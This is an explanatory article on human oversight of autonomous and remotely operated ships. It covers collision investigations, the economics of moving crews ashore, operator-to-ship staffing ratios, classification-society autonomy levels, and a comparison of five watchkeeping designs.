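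Distraction caused a fatal collision in the Houston Ship Channel on 19 July 2024. The bulk carrier Yangze 7 and the towing vessel Miss Peggy were both inbound when they collided. Miss Peggy capsized, and one of the five people on board died. The pilot directing the Yangze 7 had been on a 39-minute phone call, unrelated to the ship's operation, with a colleague who was piloting another vessel, according to the NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* (2026). A fatal collision between a Coast Guard cutter and a small boat off Puerto Rico in 2022 happened because neither kept a proper lookout, the NTSB found in *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023).

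On the Yangze 7, a person with a full view of the channel stopped paying attention to it, whereas the pilot on Lake Erie would have seen nothing even if attentive. Better discipline might prevent the first kind of accident but not the second, which results from how somebody set up the watch. A pilot can fairly be held personally accountable for making a long private call, but an organisation that accepts a watch without cameras is at least as accountable as the person who keeps it.

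Removing the crew may also make organisations more willing to take risks. In a separate report on a capsized USV, CHIRP asks whether the owners and decision-makers accepted a higher chance of an incident because nobody was on board. Accepting more risk is reasonable to some extent, since losing a boat is far better than losing a sailor. But a risk assessment that counts only the people on the uncrewed vessel leaves out the man thrown to the deck on Lake Erie and all six people at risk in the wind farm, who were on the other vessel in each case.

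### Explanations without liability

Safety investigators look for causes so that others can avoid the same accident. Under the British regulations printed in MAIB's interim report, investigators do not aim to determine liability, and they apportion blame only where they need to in order to explain what happened. The report is inadmissible in court proceedings about liability unless the Chief Inspector or a court decides otherwise. American law similarly keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

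The finding that NOAA's monitoring was insufficient doesn't require NOAA to pay for the yacht. The owner would have to prove fault with other evidence. In New Zealand, the head of the navy announced a disciplinary process, separate from the inquiry, for three of the Manawanui's officers.

This separation helps investigators get a fuller explanation, which is one part of accountability, because people are more likely to admit that they had switched off a camera or hadn't checked a panel if the report can't be used to sue them. The other part, holding someone responsible, is left to courts, employers and regulators, who may have to establish the same facts again.

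### Why a few accidents give no accident rate

Nobody can tell whether two collisions between USVs and crewed boats in 13 months is a high or low rate without knowing how many hours such vessels spent at sea and how much traffic they met.

Even if we knew how many hours USVs had spent at sea, two accidents would give only a rough estimate of the collision rate. Suppose the total was 100,000 hours over the period and these were the only two collisions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one collision per 14,000 hours to one per 410,000. The real count is probably higher than two, because a small USV can have a minor collision without anyone outside the company hearing of it, while a death on a crewed ship almost always leads to an investigation.

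A US Navy exercise with its own USVs produced a usable intervention rate. People intervened 157 times, or once every 28 hours, Shephard Media reports, which implies roughly 4,400 hours of operation. More than two-thirds of the interventions were unrelated to autonomy and were made to deal with communications equipment or for the operators' convenience. Nine concerned the software's manoeuvring decisions, or about one every 490 hours.

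The programme's manager considered the crew overly cautious, so some of the nine interventions may have been unnecessary. The figure also counts interventions rather than accidents, and naval vessels on an exercise don't meet the traffic of a harbour or a wind farm. But because the hours are known, another owner could collect the same figure and compare it, which isn't possible with the collisions on Lake Erie and at Greater Gabbard.

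Accident reports also leave out every occasion when the watch worked. If the pilot on Lake Erie had switched on the cameras, seen the yacht and moved the USV 20 metres, there would have been no accident for the NTSB to investigate.

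## What autonomy saves and what oversight costs

A desk in a remote operations centre costs the same whether or not anything goes wrong, and an owner has to compare that cost with what the ship saves by sailing with fewer people or none. Most of the savings are still forecasts. *Costs and Benefits of Autonomous Shipping* (2021), a literature review, described in-depth estimates as in their infancy, and since then only a few cargo ships have come close to sailing without a crew.

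Three studies have modelled the economics of specific autonomous ships. Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (*Quantitative assessment*, 2015) calculated costs for the MUNIN project's ship, a 230-metre bulk carrier that would normally have a crew of about 20. Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg (*A task-based analysis of the economic viability*, 2021) studied a 135-metre container ship sailing between Belfast and Antwerp, using crew costs from a Dutch shipping company. Dantas and Theotokatos (*A framework for the economic-environmental feasibility assessment of short-sea shipping autonomous vessels*, 2023) modelled a 75-metre ship that delivers feed to Norwegian fish farms with seven people on board. All three studies assume that the technology works, that the authorities allow it, and that one operator watches six ships, a ratio MUNIN chose without showing that it was safe.

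### The claimed gains

| Gain | Best figure | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew wages and related costs | $945,000 a year | Industry averages | Kretschmann and colleagues |
| Crew wages, coastal ship | €1.17 million a year | A company's actual costs | Kooij and colleagues |
| Weight of living quarters | 10–15% of the empty ship | Engineering estimate | Dantas and Theotokatos |
| Carbon emissions, from a lighter, lower ship using less power | 8–11% | Model | Dantas and Theotokatos |
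| Port stays for crew changes, rest and supplies | About 15% of the week | Ship tracking data | Dantas and Theotokatos |
| Fewer collisions and sinkings | "Slightly" to ten times lower risk | Risk model | Kretschmann and colleagues |

The number of people exposed to danger on board can be counted without a model. It falls from seven, 11 or 20 to zero, though people on other vessels remain at risk.

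The table excludes fuel saved by steadier navigation because software that picks a calmer route or steers with smaller rudder movements saves just as much fuel with a captain on the bridge. Kretschmann and colleagues left out better weather routing for the same reason.

Figures from vessels in service should be read with similar care. SINTEF reports that Reach Remote 1 cuts emissions by 90 percent and crew requirements by 75 percent, but it is a 24-metre boat doing work that used to need a large offshore ship. SINTEF adds that cargo ships won't get the same environmental benefit from remote operation alone, because they still have to carry freight. *Plain sailing for Yara Birkeland*, which Aasen wrote for the technology's supplier, reports that the ship uses 70 percent less energy per container than road transport. That is a good argument for electric ships over lorries, but a fully crewed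 electric ship would save nearly as much energy.

The collision figure is the weakest because it comes from a master's thesis, and Kretschmann and colleagues call the risk "slightly lower" in their introduction but around ten times lower in their summary. Martin Shaw, quoted in IMarEST's *Human element on autonomous vessels*, objects to comparing uncrewed ships with the whole industry's accident record. A large share of accidents happens in trades that will be the last to go uncrewed, while the safest ships may go first. A fair comparison would use crewed ships of similar quality on similar routes.

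### MUNIN's estimate and what came later

Kretschmann and colleagues added up costs over 25 years as a present value, which counts later money for less, in this case by 8 percent a year. Their main scenario, in millions of dollars per ship, looks like this:

| Change from a crewed bulk carrier | Present value |
|---|---|
| No crew | +10.5 |
| Shore centre, and maintenance crews in port | −2.8 |
| More expensive ship | −3.4 |
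| Crews who board for each port call | −3.2 |
| **Gain from moving the crew alone** | **+1.1** |
| Lower fuel use | +5.9 |
| **Total gain** | **+7.0** |

The total saving is about 4 percent of the ship's lifetime cost, and most of it comes from fuel. Removing the living quarters makes the ship 7.6 percent lighter when empty, which saves an estimated 2.6 percent of fuel. Lower wind resistance cuts propulsion power by another 1 percent or so, and the ship needs about 40 percent less electricity at sea without heating, kitchens and laundry.

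The same project's engineers had concluded that an uncrewed ship should burn distillate fuel, because heavy fuel oil was too risky without engineers on board. If only the uncrewed ship switched to distillate, the $7 million gain would become a loss of $29.7 million. If both ships burned distillate, as strict emission rules might require, the uncrewed ship would gain $8.5 million. The choice of fuel therefore affects the result far more than the cost of oversight does.

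The cost of oversight still determines whether moving the crew ashore saves money by itself. The planned centre would have 169 employees for 90 ships. Each shift would have 15 operators, supported by three backups, three supervisors, three engineers and three captains. That is six ships per operator, but only 3.3 per person on duty. The centre's staff would cost $116,000 a year per ship, or 12 percent of the crew costs they would replace.

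The study assumes that operators earn a third officer's wage on an international pay scale, $2,946 a month. With the study's wages, going from six ships per operator to three raises costs by about $55,000 a year per ship. The $1.1 million gain from moving the crew ashore disappears at roughly two ships per operator. The $7 million gain would still be about $4 million with one operator per ship, because the fuel saving doesn't depend on the number of ships per operator. If all shore wages were twice as high, moving the crew ashore without other changes would lose money even at six ships per operator.

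Later studies disagree on how much autonomy saves. Dantas and Theotokatos estimate that converting the feed ship would cut its lifetime cost by 1 to 12 percent, and that designing it without living quarters would save another 3 to 4 percent. *An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (2022) mentions preliminary estimates that the extra cost of automation cancels out the crew savings. Shaw says that shipowners have little interest in uncrewed ships or in paying more for them, and that ports would also have to spend heavily. The disagreement is unsurprising for ocean shipping, where crew costs are spread over a huge cargo. *A Quantitative Analysis of Possible Futures of Autonomous Transport* (2018) forecast that autonomy would bring a quick and permanent cost advantage in every mode of transport except ocean shipping.

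### The staffing model

A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,700 of them after holidays, sickness and training. A desk staffed at all hours therefore needs

8,760 / 1,700 = 5.15 people

Assuming 5.15 people to staff a desk around the clock is more realistic than the 4.2 that 40-hour weeks alone would suggest. Kretschmann and colleagues use 5.7 and mention that Swedish vessel traffic centres need seven. At 5.15, each ship requires about five people if the desk watches only that ship, or 1.7 if it watches three.

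The container ship in Kooij and colleagues' study has 11 people on board, and the owner pays two full crews because seafarers need time off. Staff at a shore desk can replace only the people who navigate. Somebody still has to moor the ship, supervise loading and maintain the engines. The owner therefore saves less than if the five people needed for a desk replaced all 22 seafarers, which would save a lot even if each desk oversaw only one ship.

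The break-even ratio is the number of ships at which a desk costs as much as the positions it replaces:

break-even ratio = yearly cost of one desk / yearly cost of the positions replaced on each ship

Kooij and colleagues staff the desk with 5.7 people per position, all paid as chief officers. With its share of a backup operator and a supervisor, the desk costs about €739,000 a year at seafarers' wages. Employing people ashore can cost up to 59 percent more, which would bring the annual total to as much as €1.17 million. The table applies these figures to different parts of the crew.

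| Positions replaced on each ship | Yearly cost, including relief | Break-even, seafarers' wages | Break-even, shore wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain only | €216,000 | 3.4 ships | 5.4 ships |
| Captain and two deck officers | €497,000 | 1.5 ships | 2.4 ships |
| Whole crew of 11 | €1,174,000 | 0.6 ships | 1.0 ship |
| Whole crew, minus the cost of other shore services | €809,000 or €625,000 | 0.9 ships | 1.9 ships |

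The fewer crew members a shore operator replaces on each ship, the more ships that operator has to watch for the move to save money. Moving all three navigators ashore saves money at two or three ships per operator. Moving only the captain requires four to six, which is more than the simulator evidence supports for someone who also has to intervene.

Kooij and colleagues found hardly any financial difference between a ship with three people on board and one with two. Removing the third person, the captain, saves €216,000 a year. But the ship then needs a shore centre and a better navigation system, which together add between €143,000 and €215,000 a year, even at six ships per operator, and so offset about two-thirds to nearly all of the saving.

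The last row applies to a ship trading internationally, because under the MASS Code the master can move ashore only when everyone else has left the ship. The other shore services cost €364,000 to €549,000 a year. Most of that pays for an agent to supervise the ship in port, which costs more than monitoring its navigation when each operator watches six ships. Even so, the fully uncrewed ship breaks even when each operator watches only one or two ships, not counting the cost of any extra equipment for its engines.

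At Massterly, one chief engineer ashore now covers three ships. If each ship used to employ two chief engineers in rotation, the shore position replaces six people. Staffing it at all hours takes 5.15 people, so the three ships together save less than one job. The saving is larger if the engineer works days and is on call at night, as engineers on many ships already do, or if one engineer can cover more ships.

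All these ratios assume Dutch crew costs. According to Kooij and colleagues, an Algerian crew costs less than 20 percent as much, or under €235,000 a year for the whole ship. The port agent alone would cost more than that. None of their concepts would then be financially worthwhile, so an owner who already hires cheap crews has little financial reason to replace them with Europeans working ashore. Norway is a better place to start because its seafarers are expensive.

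### Paying two crews at once

The break-even calculation starts when the crew leaves, which can be years after the shore centre opens. In 2017 the plan for Yara Birkeland was to sail with a crew in 2018, by remote control in 2019 and autonomously in 2020, according to gCaptain's *World’s First Zero Emission Fully Autonomous Ship Planned for 2020*. By late 2022 the shipping association BIMCO (2022) expected the crew to move ashore in 2023, but the captain was still on board in mid-2026.

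Trials have the same double staffing. gCaptain's *Fish Farm Support Vessel Completes Complex Autonomous Voyage in Norway* describes a voyage of about 160 nautical miles in which a captain and an engineer monitored the vessel from Ålesund and sometimes took control, while a crew stayed on board for safety and regulatory reasons. Double staffing is sensible for a trial, but an owner who continues it for years pays for both the crew on board and the team on shore.

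Delay is expensive because early savings count most in a present value. At MUNIN's 8 percent rate, the first six of 25 years account for 43 percent of the value of a constant yearly saving. If the bulk carrier had to keep its crew for six years, the owner would lose about $4.5 million of the $10.5 million crew saving. That loss is four times the gain from moving the crew alone. The ship would also need living quarters for those years, so the owner could not build the lighter hull that provides most of the fuel saving.

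Yara says that its ship, the Yara Birkeland, has a very long payback period, although the company saves money on every container the ship carries. Kooij and colleagues report that the ship cost about €30 million, roughly five times as much as a conventional ship of the same size, and that the batteries account for a significant part of the difference. Neither the long payback period nor the energy savings are therefore good evidence for or against autonomy.

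Owners of ocean-going ships may prefer a smaller step that MUNIN also considered, leaving the bridge empty at night while someone ashore keeps watch. Two fewer officers would save $112,000 a year and the night watch ashore would cost $31,000, leaving $81,000 a year. That is worth about $859,000 over the ship's life, so the extra navigation equipment and its maintenance must cost less than that to save money. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), Polaris Shipping is considering a similar empty bridge for the open ocean. If Polaris keeps all its officers, the system will have to pay for itself through better rest and fewer accidents.

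### Licences, links and lost time

Equipment is a small part of the cost of a remote operations centre. Kretschmann and colleagues estimated that MUNIN's centre would cost $2.1 million to set up, half of it for five emergency rooms with simulators, plus $874,000 a year for rent, power, software support and training. Spread over 90 ships, that is about $24,000 per ship up front and $9,700 per ship each year. A workstation with five screens costs about $24,000, and staffing it costs more than $270,000 a year.

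The operators' qualifications affect the cost more. MarineLink reports that the master mariners at the OMS centre in Singapore keep a continuous professional watch. On MUNIN's pay scale, a master earns nearly twice as much as a third officer. Paying MUNIN's operators and backups as masters would add about $53,000 a year per ship, which is half the gain from moving the crew alone. The higher wage may be worth it, since the operators have to take over when the software can't handle a situation.

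MUNIN's list of centre costs doesn't include satellite data. The assumed 10 percent increase in the ship's price covers backup communication equipment, but not the monthly data bill. The gain from moving the crew is equivalent to about $103,000 a year, so a link that cost $8,600 a month more than the ship's existing one would cancel it. This is less of a problem near the coast, where mobile networks are available.

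Cautious stops use up ship time, which for the uncrewed bulk carrier costs about $600 an hour in capital and running costs, excluding fuel. About three hours of extra waiting a week would cancel the gain from moving the crew. The extra waiting could come from a fallback state that activates too easily, or from operators who stop safe manoeuvres. A ten-minute stop is trivial on a 14-day ocean crossing, but it adds a sixth to Yara Birkeland's one-hour trip and may make the ship lose its place at the quay.

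### Which gains survive close supervision

Crew safety and the lighter hull don't depend on how many ships each operator watches. An owner could assign a separate operator to each ship and still get both benefits in full, as long as nobody lives on board. Marit still has two people on board, who need cabins, heating, food and life rafts almost as much as ten would, so it gets little of either benefit.

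An autonomous ship under human oversight could still skip port stays made for the crew. Dantas and Theotokatos assume it would use the time to sail more slowly, which saves far more fuel than the redesigned hull does. If the feed ship turned half of its avoidable waiting time into sailing time, carbon emissions would fall by 28 to 33 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent from the new design alone. It is doubtful that all of that saving comes from autonomy, because about half of the time they count as avoidable is spent waiting for supplies at the feed factory, and a crewed ship could also sail more slowly instead of waiting there. Slower sailing would also require more oversight, since the ship would be under way for 108 hours a week instead of 83.

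Autonomy also allows better use of berths, and close supervision doesn't remove this gain. In ABB's *Control is the key*, the human behaviour specialist Benjamin Brooks suggests that it could be worth more than cutting crews. A ship that communicates with the port and arrives when its berth is free saves time, even if an operator has to approve each turn on the way.

Labour savings and fast decisions both depend on looser supervision, since a ship that needs approval for each turn has to wait. With a human on the loop, who monitors the ship and can intervene, decisions stay fast, but the owner still pays for the monitoring. It therefore makes sense to choose the level of supervision separately for each function. Kei similarly argues that higher autonomy is not always better and that the right level depends on the operation and its risks.

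### Whether oversight pays for itself

Supporters of close supervision can reply that looking only at its cost is misleading, because autonomy would save nothing without it. This argument is most convincing for regulatory approval. According to Yara, a company has to document that a new solution is reliable before the authorities will approve it, and months of supervised sailing produce that record.

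As a rough test, suppose the container ship's owner offers to supervise three ships per operator instead of six, and the flag state lets the crew leave a year earlier in return. At seafarers' wages, the stricter ratio costs an extra €123,000 a year per ship, and the year without a crew saves €563,000 after paying for the desk and the other shore services. That saving would pay for the stricter ratio for about four and a half years. At shore wages, the ratio costs an extra €196,000 a year and the saving is €233,000, enough for just over one year. The owner could then relax the ratio if the record justified it. If the stricter ratio doesn't speed up approval, it only adds to the owner's costs.

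Lower insurance premiums are a weaker argument for autonomy. Insurance for MUNIN's bulk carrier costs about $313,000 a year, and the ship's share of the shore centre costs roughly $126,000, so insurers would have to cut the premium by 40 percent to offset that share. The container ship's premium is only €62,400, at most about half the cost of its supervision, so even free insurance would not cover it. Kooij and colleagues assume no discount and calculate the premium as a share of the ship's value, so adding equipment raises it.

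Oversight probably matters more for getting insurance at all. Under English law, a policy for a voyage includes an implied promise that the ship is seaworthy, and Kretschmann and colleagues argued in 2015 that a ship in breach of the safety conventions might be uninsurable. They also found gaps in the standard policies of the time. One common set of clauses covered negligence by the master, officers and crew but did not mention staff in a shore centre, and hull policies generally excluded cyberattacks. An owner who moves the watch ashore needs a policy that covers both, or the supervision may create an uninsured risk.

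Avoided accidents could be worth more, but that depends on how good the software is. Suppose an unsupervised ship would have one serious collision every 20 years, and an operator would prevent half of them. Supervision at $126,000 a year then pays for itself if the average collision costs more than about $5 million, which is plausible for a large ship. If better software cuts the unsupervised rate to one collision every 100 years, the average collision has to cost about $25 million. That is about two-thirds of the price of the uncrewed bulk carrier, and most collisions don't sink the ship.

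The owner doesn't bear all of that cost either. Insurance pays for much of the damage, and the Solong owners' liability was limited to about $20 million for all claimants together. So supervision can be worth its cost to everyone at sea and still lose money for the company that pays for it. As the software improves, owners will have more financial reason to cut supervision, even where a flag state has good reason to keep it.

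## Oversight designs compared

A shipowner may want less supervision than the flag state does. They can choose between five basic oversight designs, which differ in who decides when the ship turns, who watches the traffic, and what happens when something fails.

On a supervised bridge, the navigation system makes the turns while an officer watches and can override it. If the system fails, the officer takes over the steering. Yara Birkeland has sailed this way, though its first such voyages did not include automatic avoidance of other ships. Software that only advises the officer is already becoming common. According to The Maritime Executive, the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai installs a navigation support system from its subsidiary Avikus as standard equipment on new ships.

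In the empty-bridge design, the crew is on board but nobody keeps watch while certain low-risk conditions hold. The software makes any decision to turn and calls an officer when a condition no longer holds or a system fails. Polaris Shipping's ore carriers are the main candidates.

At a one-ship desk, a remote operator watches a single ship continuously and either steers it or supervises the software that does. If the data link fails, the ship has to stay safe in a fallback state without the operator's help. Reach Remote 1 is probably the best example of this design.

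At a shared desk, one operator is responsible for several ships and attends to a ship when it raises an alert. Until then, the software makes all the decisions. If two ships raise alerts at once, one has to wait unless a colleague can help. No large cargo ship is known to sail this way yet. Massterly's three-ship desk handles only machinery, so Ocean Infinity's coastal surveillance work is a closer example of this design.

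Nobody continuously monitors an unwatched ship. The software enters a fallback state if it gets into trouble, and people review the logs later. No civil cargo ship is known to work like this, and the MASS Code has no category for such a ship. The uncrewed boat on Lake Erie unintentionally came close to this design because its pilot had the cameras switched off.

### How existing standards classify the designs

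The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary *Ships and marine technology* (2022) sorts operators' actions into four control modes. In monitoring, operators watch without influencing the ship's essential processes. In strategic control, they issue instructions for a whole fleet, much like a master's standing orders. In tactical control, they change the software's objectives, such as the minimum distance to other ships, and the software calculates the manoeuvre. In direct control, they set something specific themselves, such as a waypoint.

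ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) divides every function into four steps: monitoring, analysis, decision and action. The software always does the monitoring and analysis. A person decides and acts at the "smart" level and shares both steps with the software at the semi-autonomous level. At the autonomous level, the software performs all four steps, and the person only supervises and can override it. A separate code gives the operator's location (OP for on board, RO for remote) and the attention required (1 for continuous, 2 for set intervals, 3 for as needed).

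DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* distinguishes remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. Under supervised autonomy, the system acts without waiting for approval but shows the operator its planned actions in real time. Under full autonomy, a person stops or overrides the system only in exceptional circumstances.

None of the three publications mentions the five designs, so the matches below are judgements.

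| Design | ISO control mode | ABS supervision level | DNV mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised bridge | Monitoring, then tactical or direct | OP1 | Supervised autonomy |
| Empty bridge | Strategic, then direct after a call | OP3 | Close to full autonomy while the bridge is empty |
| One-ship desk | Monitoring or direct | RO1 | Remote control or supervised autonomy |
| Shared desk | Monitoring, then tactical or direct | RO3, or RO2 with regular rounds | Between supervised and full autonomy |
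| Unwatched ship | Strategic only | None | Full autonomy |

Even with a full crew, a ship can come close to full autonomy for a few hours, because an officer asleep in a cabin can't follow the software's planned actions in real time.

ABS typically pairs RO3, a remote operator who responds only as needed, with functions in which the software does all four steps. This is sensible, because an operator who isn't watching can't make decisions the software leaves to a person. But ABS also allows OP3, the same level of attention on board, for semi-autonomous functions. This would be hard to justify for navigation at night, since a decision might be needed before the officer can reach the bridge.

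The codes also leave out much of what matters for safety. Under RO2, the company that runs the ship chooses the interval between checks and records it in the concept of operations, so the same code could cover a check every five minutes or every hour. Neither the ABS code nor DNV's includes the number of ships per operator. An inspector who wants to know whether an operator oversees one ship or several has to read the documents behind the certificate.

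The French classification society Bureau Veritas notes in *Different Degrees of Control* (2024) that the industry has not settled on a framework. It rates automation and control separately. *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024) defines automation as how much decision-making people hand over to the system, while the control scale tracks the gradual transfer of control from ship to shore. Two scales are better than one because a ship with an empty bridge can be highly automated and have no control from shore.

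### Leaving the bridge empty

The Polaris project is still a paper study. In June, ABS (2026) announced an agreement between four companies to develop the concept for one of Polaris's 325,000-tonne ore carriers, which spend much of their time in the open ocean. Polaris will use its operating data to define the boundary between human and automated operation and work out how quickly its crews respond. Avikus will specify the navigation system, and HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the ship's design. ABS will review safety and list the gaps between the concept and current rules.

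The response times could be the most useful result, because the best figures available now are captains' recollections. ABS is both a partner in the study and its reviewer, so a flag state would benefit from a second opinion.

*B0*, an earlier concept from the technology company ABB, is more specific about how an empty bridge would work. Lehtovaara and Tervo use the name for a bridge with nobody on watch, and would let the officer leave only in good weather and clear visibility, with the engine room running unattended and no radio traffic. There must also be no land or other fixed object ahead and no vessel on course to pass too close.

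Before leaving the bridge, the officer would test the navigation equipment and alarms, confirm that the conditions for leaving were met, and record these checks in the logbook. After an accident, an investigator could use this record to identify who judged it safe to leave. An alarm on the bridge would call the officer first and then the captain. An engine alarm that requires an engineer would also call the officer back. Every measurement used to justify leaving the bridge empty would need at least two independent sources.

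Lehtovaara and Tervo argue that an officer who gets a warning will be more alert than one who has watched a situation build up slowly, but they give no measurements. The argument is plausible with respect to fatigue, since hours of watching an empty sea are tiring, but the officer who gets the warning starts with no knowledge of the traffic.

The time estimates look too generous. They are based on a radar range of up to 96 nautical miles, at which two ships heading towards each other at 15 knots each would have three hours and 12 minutes before they met. But the curve of the earth hides most targets until they are much closer. A radar antenna 40 metres above the water can detect a ship 30 metres high at about 26 nautical miles, which leaves 52 minutes, still plenty of time to wake an officer.

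Small boats are the main difficulty because they return weak radar echoes. Lehtovaara and Tervo propose infrared cameras and software that recognises other vessels by their lights. Until somebody has tested such equipment against unlit or badly lit boats, it would be prudent to leave the bridge empty only by day. Owners will not like this, since a large part of the appeal of an empty bridge is that officers can sleep at night.

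### One person aboard and one ashore

On some vessels, part of the work could move ashore while somebody stays on board. MF Estelle is a canal ferry in central Stockholm with one operator and room for 24 passengers. Once the operator starts a crossing, the ferry sails and docks by itself. In *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios*, Bram, Costa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a remote operator would help when somebody falls into the water.

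Three mariners took part in three drills, in which a life vest stood in for the casualty. In two drills, a single operator did everything on board, with a safety officer on the phone. In the third, one mariner stayed on deck while another steered from the ferry's bridge, with the view outside blocked to simulate a remote desk.

The operators working alone had to walk back and forth between the controls and the rescue gate, and the vest drifted off while they did. They rated this approach the hardest part of the rescue. At one point, the operator forgot to cut the power, so the automatic system that holds the ferry in position restarted the thrusters and pushed the vest away.

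With a second person steering, the mariner on deck could stay at the gate and prepare the rescue sling early, but the pair needed several attempts. The remote operator struggled to find the vest on the cameras, and the ferry's laser scanner, which can pick up birds and canoeists, did not detect it. The mariner therefore called out the vest's direction and distance, but sometimes lost sight of it while handling the sling.

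With the steering moved ashore, the person on deck no longer had to steer but had to describe the scene to an operator who couldn't see it. The two also depended on a mobile phone, and in one of the drills a phone fell into the canal. A single drill can't show whether the mixed crew would be faster. The mock desk also made remote steering look easier than it is, since the operator could feel the ferry move and the thrusters vibrate.

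The division of work also raises the question of who is in command. The MASS Code excludes passenger ships, but if applied to ferries, its rule that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is would put the person at the rescue gate in command of a ferry steered from shore. That can work if both people know the arrangement beforehand. The captain on a conventional bridge also often gives orders while someone else steers, but there the two can see the same water.

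### A fishing boat at night

Suppose a cargo ship is making 12 knots on a clear night. A ten-metre fishing boat, with no transponder to broadcast its position, is crossing from starboard at six knots, at right angles to the ship's course. They are on a collision course, and the ship has to give way. They close at 13.4 knots. The boat's brightest lights should be visible at two miles, about nine minutes before the collision, but the software recognises the boat only at one mile, with 268 seconds left. If the ship needs 120 seconds to get clear, as in the head-on example, somebody has 148 seconds to order a turn.

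The table uses the same illustrative step times as that example. The officer called to the empty bridge takes 2.9 minutes to arrive and understand the situation, which is the average captains gave for emergencies in the study by Wróbel and colleagues. The busy operator first spends another 2.5 minutes on a different ship.

| Design | Who reacts to the alert | Seconds until the order | Margin in seconds |
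|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised bridge | Officer on watch | 76 | 72 |
| Empty bridge | Officer from a cabin | 200 | −52 |
| One-ship desk | Remote operator | 80 | 68 |
| Shared desk, operator free | Remote operator | 80 | 68 |
| Shared desk, operator busy | Remote operator | 230 | −82 |
| Unwatched ship | Software | 10 | 138 |

Under any of the designs, the software could turn the ship after ten seconds if it is allowed to act alone. It needs that permission when the bridge is empty or the desk is shared, because a person will sometimes respond too late. With a supervised bridge or a one-ship desk, the owner can have the software wait briefly for a person's approval.

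The result changes if the software never recognises the boat, perhaps because it mistakes the echo for waves. Zhang and colleagues list four ways an encounter can unfold. In three, the system detects the danger, and the operator accepts its solution, rejects it or gets none. In the fourth, only the operator detects the danger, so a person who waits for alerts can't help.

On a supervised bridge, the officer or the lookout has almost seven minutes between the fishing boat's lights becoming visible and the last safe turn. A remote operator with one ship has the same time in principle, provided a night camera can show a faint light and the operator is looking at the right picture. At a shared desk with MUNIN's hourly checks, the chance of a check during those seven minutes is 20 percent. If the bridge is empty or the ship is unwatched, nobody on the ship's side notices the boat, and only the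 fishing boat's crew can prevent the collision.

Who could be held accountable for the collision also depends on the design. On a supervised bridge, it would be the officer on watch and the master, as on the Solong. With an empty bridge, the logbook records which officer left and which master allowed it. But if every condition appeared to hold, they were following the company's instructions, and the company has to explain why it trusted the software to keep lookout at night.

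At a one-ship desk, the operator's responsibility would depend on whether the recordings show the boat's lights on the operator's screen. An operator at a shared desk may have been dealing properly with an engine fault on another ship, so investigators should turn to the manager who decided how many ships one person would watch. An unwatched ship has no one on duty to question, so only a manager named in advance could answer for the decision to send it out unwatched.

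### The designs side by side

E marks a cell based at least partly on evidence, such as an experiment, a survey, an accident or a ship in service. R marks a cell based on reasoning, including definitions and calculations.

| | Supervised bridge | Empty bridge | One-ship desk | Shared desk | Unwatched ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Continuity of watch** | Continuous, with lapses (E) | None until an alarm (R) | Continuous, but attention fades (E) | Divided; worse with three ships than one (E) | None (R) |
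| **Dependence on the link** | None (R) | None (R) | Total for human control, and links do fail (E) | The same, and one fault can affect every ship (R) | Low, since logs can wait (R) |
| **Labour per ship** | Existing bridge crew (E) | Existing crew, perhaps two officers fewer (R) | About five desk staff (R) | 1.7 desk staff with three ships (R) | A share of a review team (R) |
| **Speed of human action** | About a minute (R) | About three minutes (E) | Slightly over a minute (R) | A minute if free, several if busy (R) | None in time (R) |
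| **Clarity of responsibility** | High: officer and master (E) | High if the log is good (R) | High on paper (R) | Clear name, doubtful capability (R) | Company only (R) |
| **Typical failure** | Officer stops looking (E) | Software never calls (R) | Operator sees too little (E) | Two ships call at once (R) | Nobody catches a missed boat (R) |

Only nine of the table's 30 cells are based on evidence, and seven of those concern the supervised bridge and the one-ship desk. Some of that evidence is weak. "Operator sees too little" is based mainly on the Lake Erie collision, and the three-minute figure for an empty bridge comes from cases where officers called captains, rather than software calling officers. There is no evidence for the unwatched ship, which is a good reason to try it first with small, slow boats far from other traffic.

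Research on the communication link between ship and remote centre is scarce too. Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, cite a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly dealt with it. They also describe a risk assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency that separates active from passive monitoring and includes response time and workload in its estimate of how much protection an operator provides. Under that approach, an owner shouldn't claim the same protection from a shared desk as from a one-ship desk.

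Under both the empty bridge and the shared desk, a person waits for an alert, but the two designs fail in different ways. With an empty bridge, the officer on board may take longer to respond than a remote operator who is free, but can look out of the window, go down to the engine room and keep working if the link fails. The remote operator at a shared desk is already at the controls but sees only what the cameras show. The officer on board is more useful in mid-ocean, where help is days away and encounters usually develop slowly. Close to the coast, the seconds saved by the remote operator matter more, and a tug can come out if something breaks.

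### Changing the design during a voyage

A ship can use more than one oversight design during a voyage. Under the text IMO adopted, its operational envelope should include the limits for different modes of operation during a single voyage and the division of tasks between people and systems. DNV gives the example of a ship that the crew and operators ashore can both control. Its software only advises the navigator in some parts of the voyage and acts under supervision in others.

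A container ship with a full crew might have a supervised bridge along the coast and an empty one in the open ocean. Suppose an uncrewed coastal ship has its own operator in harbour approaches, 10 percent of the time, shares one with another ship in moderate traffic, 30 percent, and with two others in open water, 60 percent. On average it then needs

0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.45 desks

A ship that needs an average of 0.45 desks requires 2.3 people, at 5.15 people per desk. That is less than half the staff needed to give it its own desk at all times. Ten such ships need 4.5 desks on average, but they need six if four of them enter harbour approaches together while the other six are in open water. A centre that staffs for the average then has to make some ships wait outside.

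Each switch between oversight designs during a voyage carries a risk. A ship that switches four times per voyage and makes two voyages a week will switch about 400 times a year. If one switch in 1,000 goes wrong, a fleet of ten ships will have about four failed switches a year. Most will be harmless, but they tend to happen where traffic is getting heavier, because traffic is the reason for switching.

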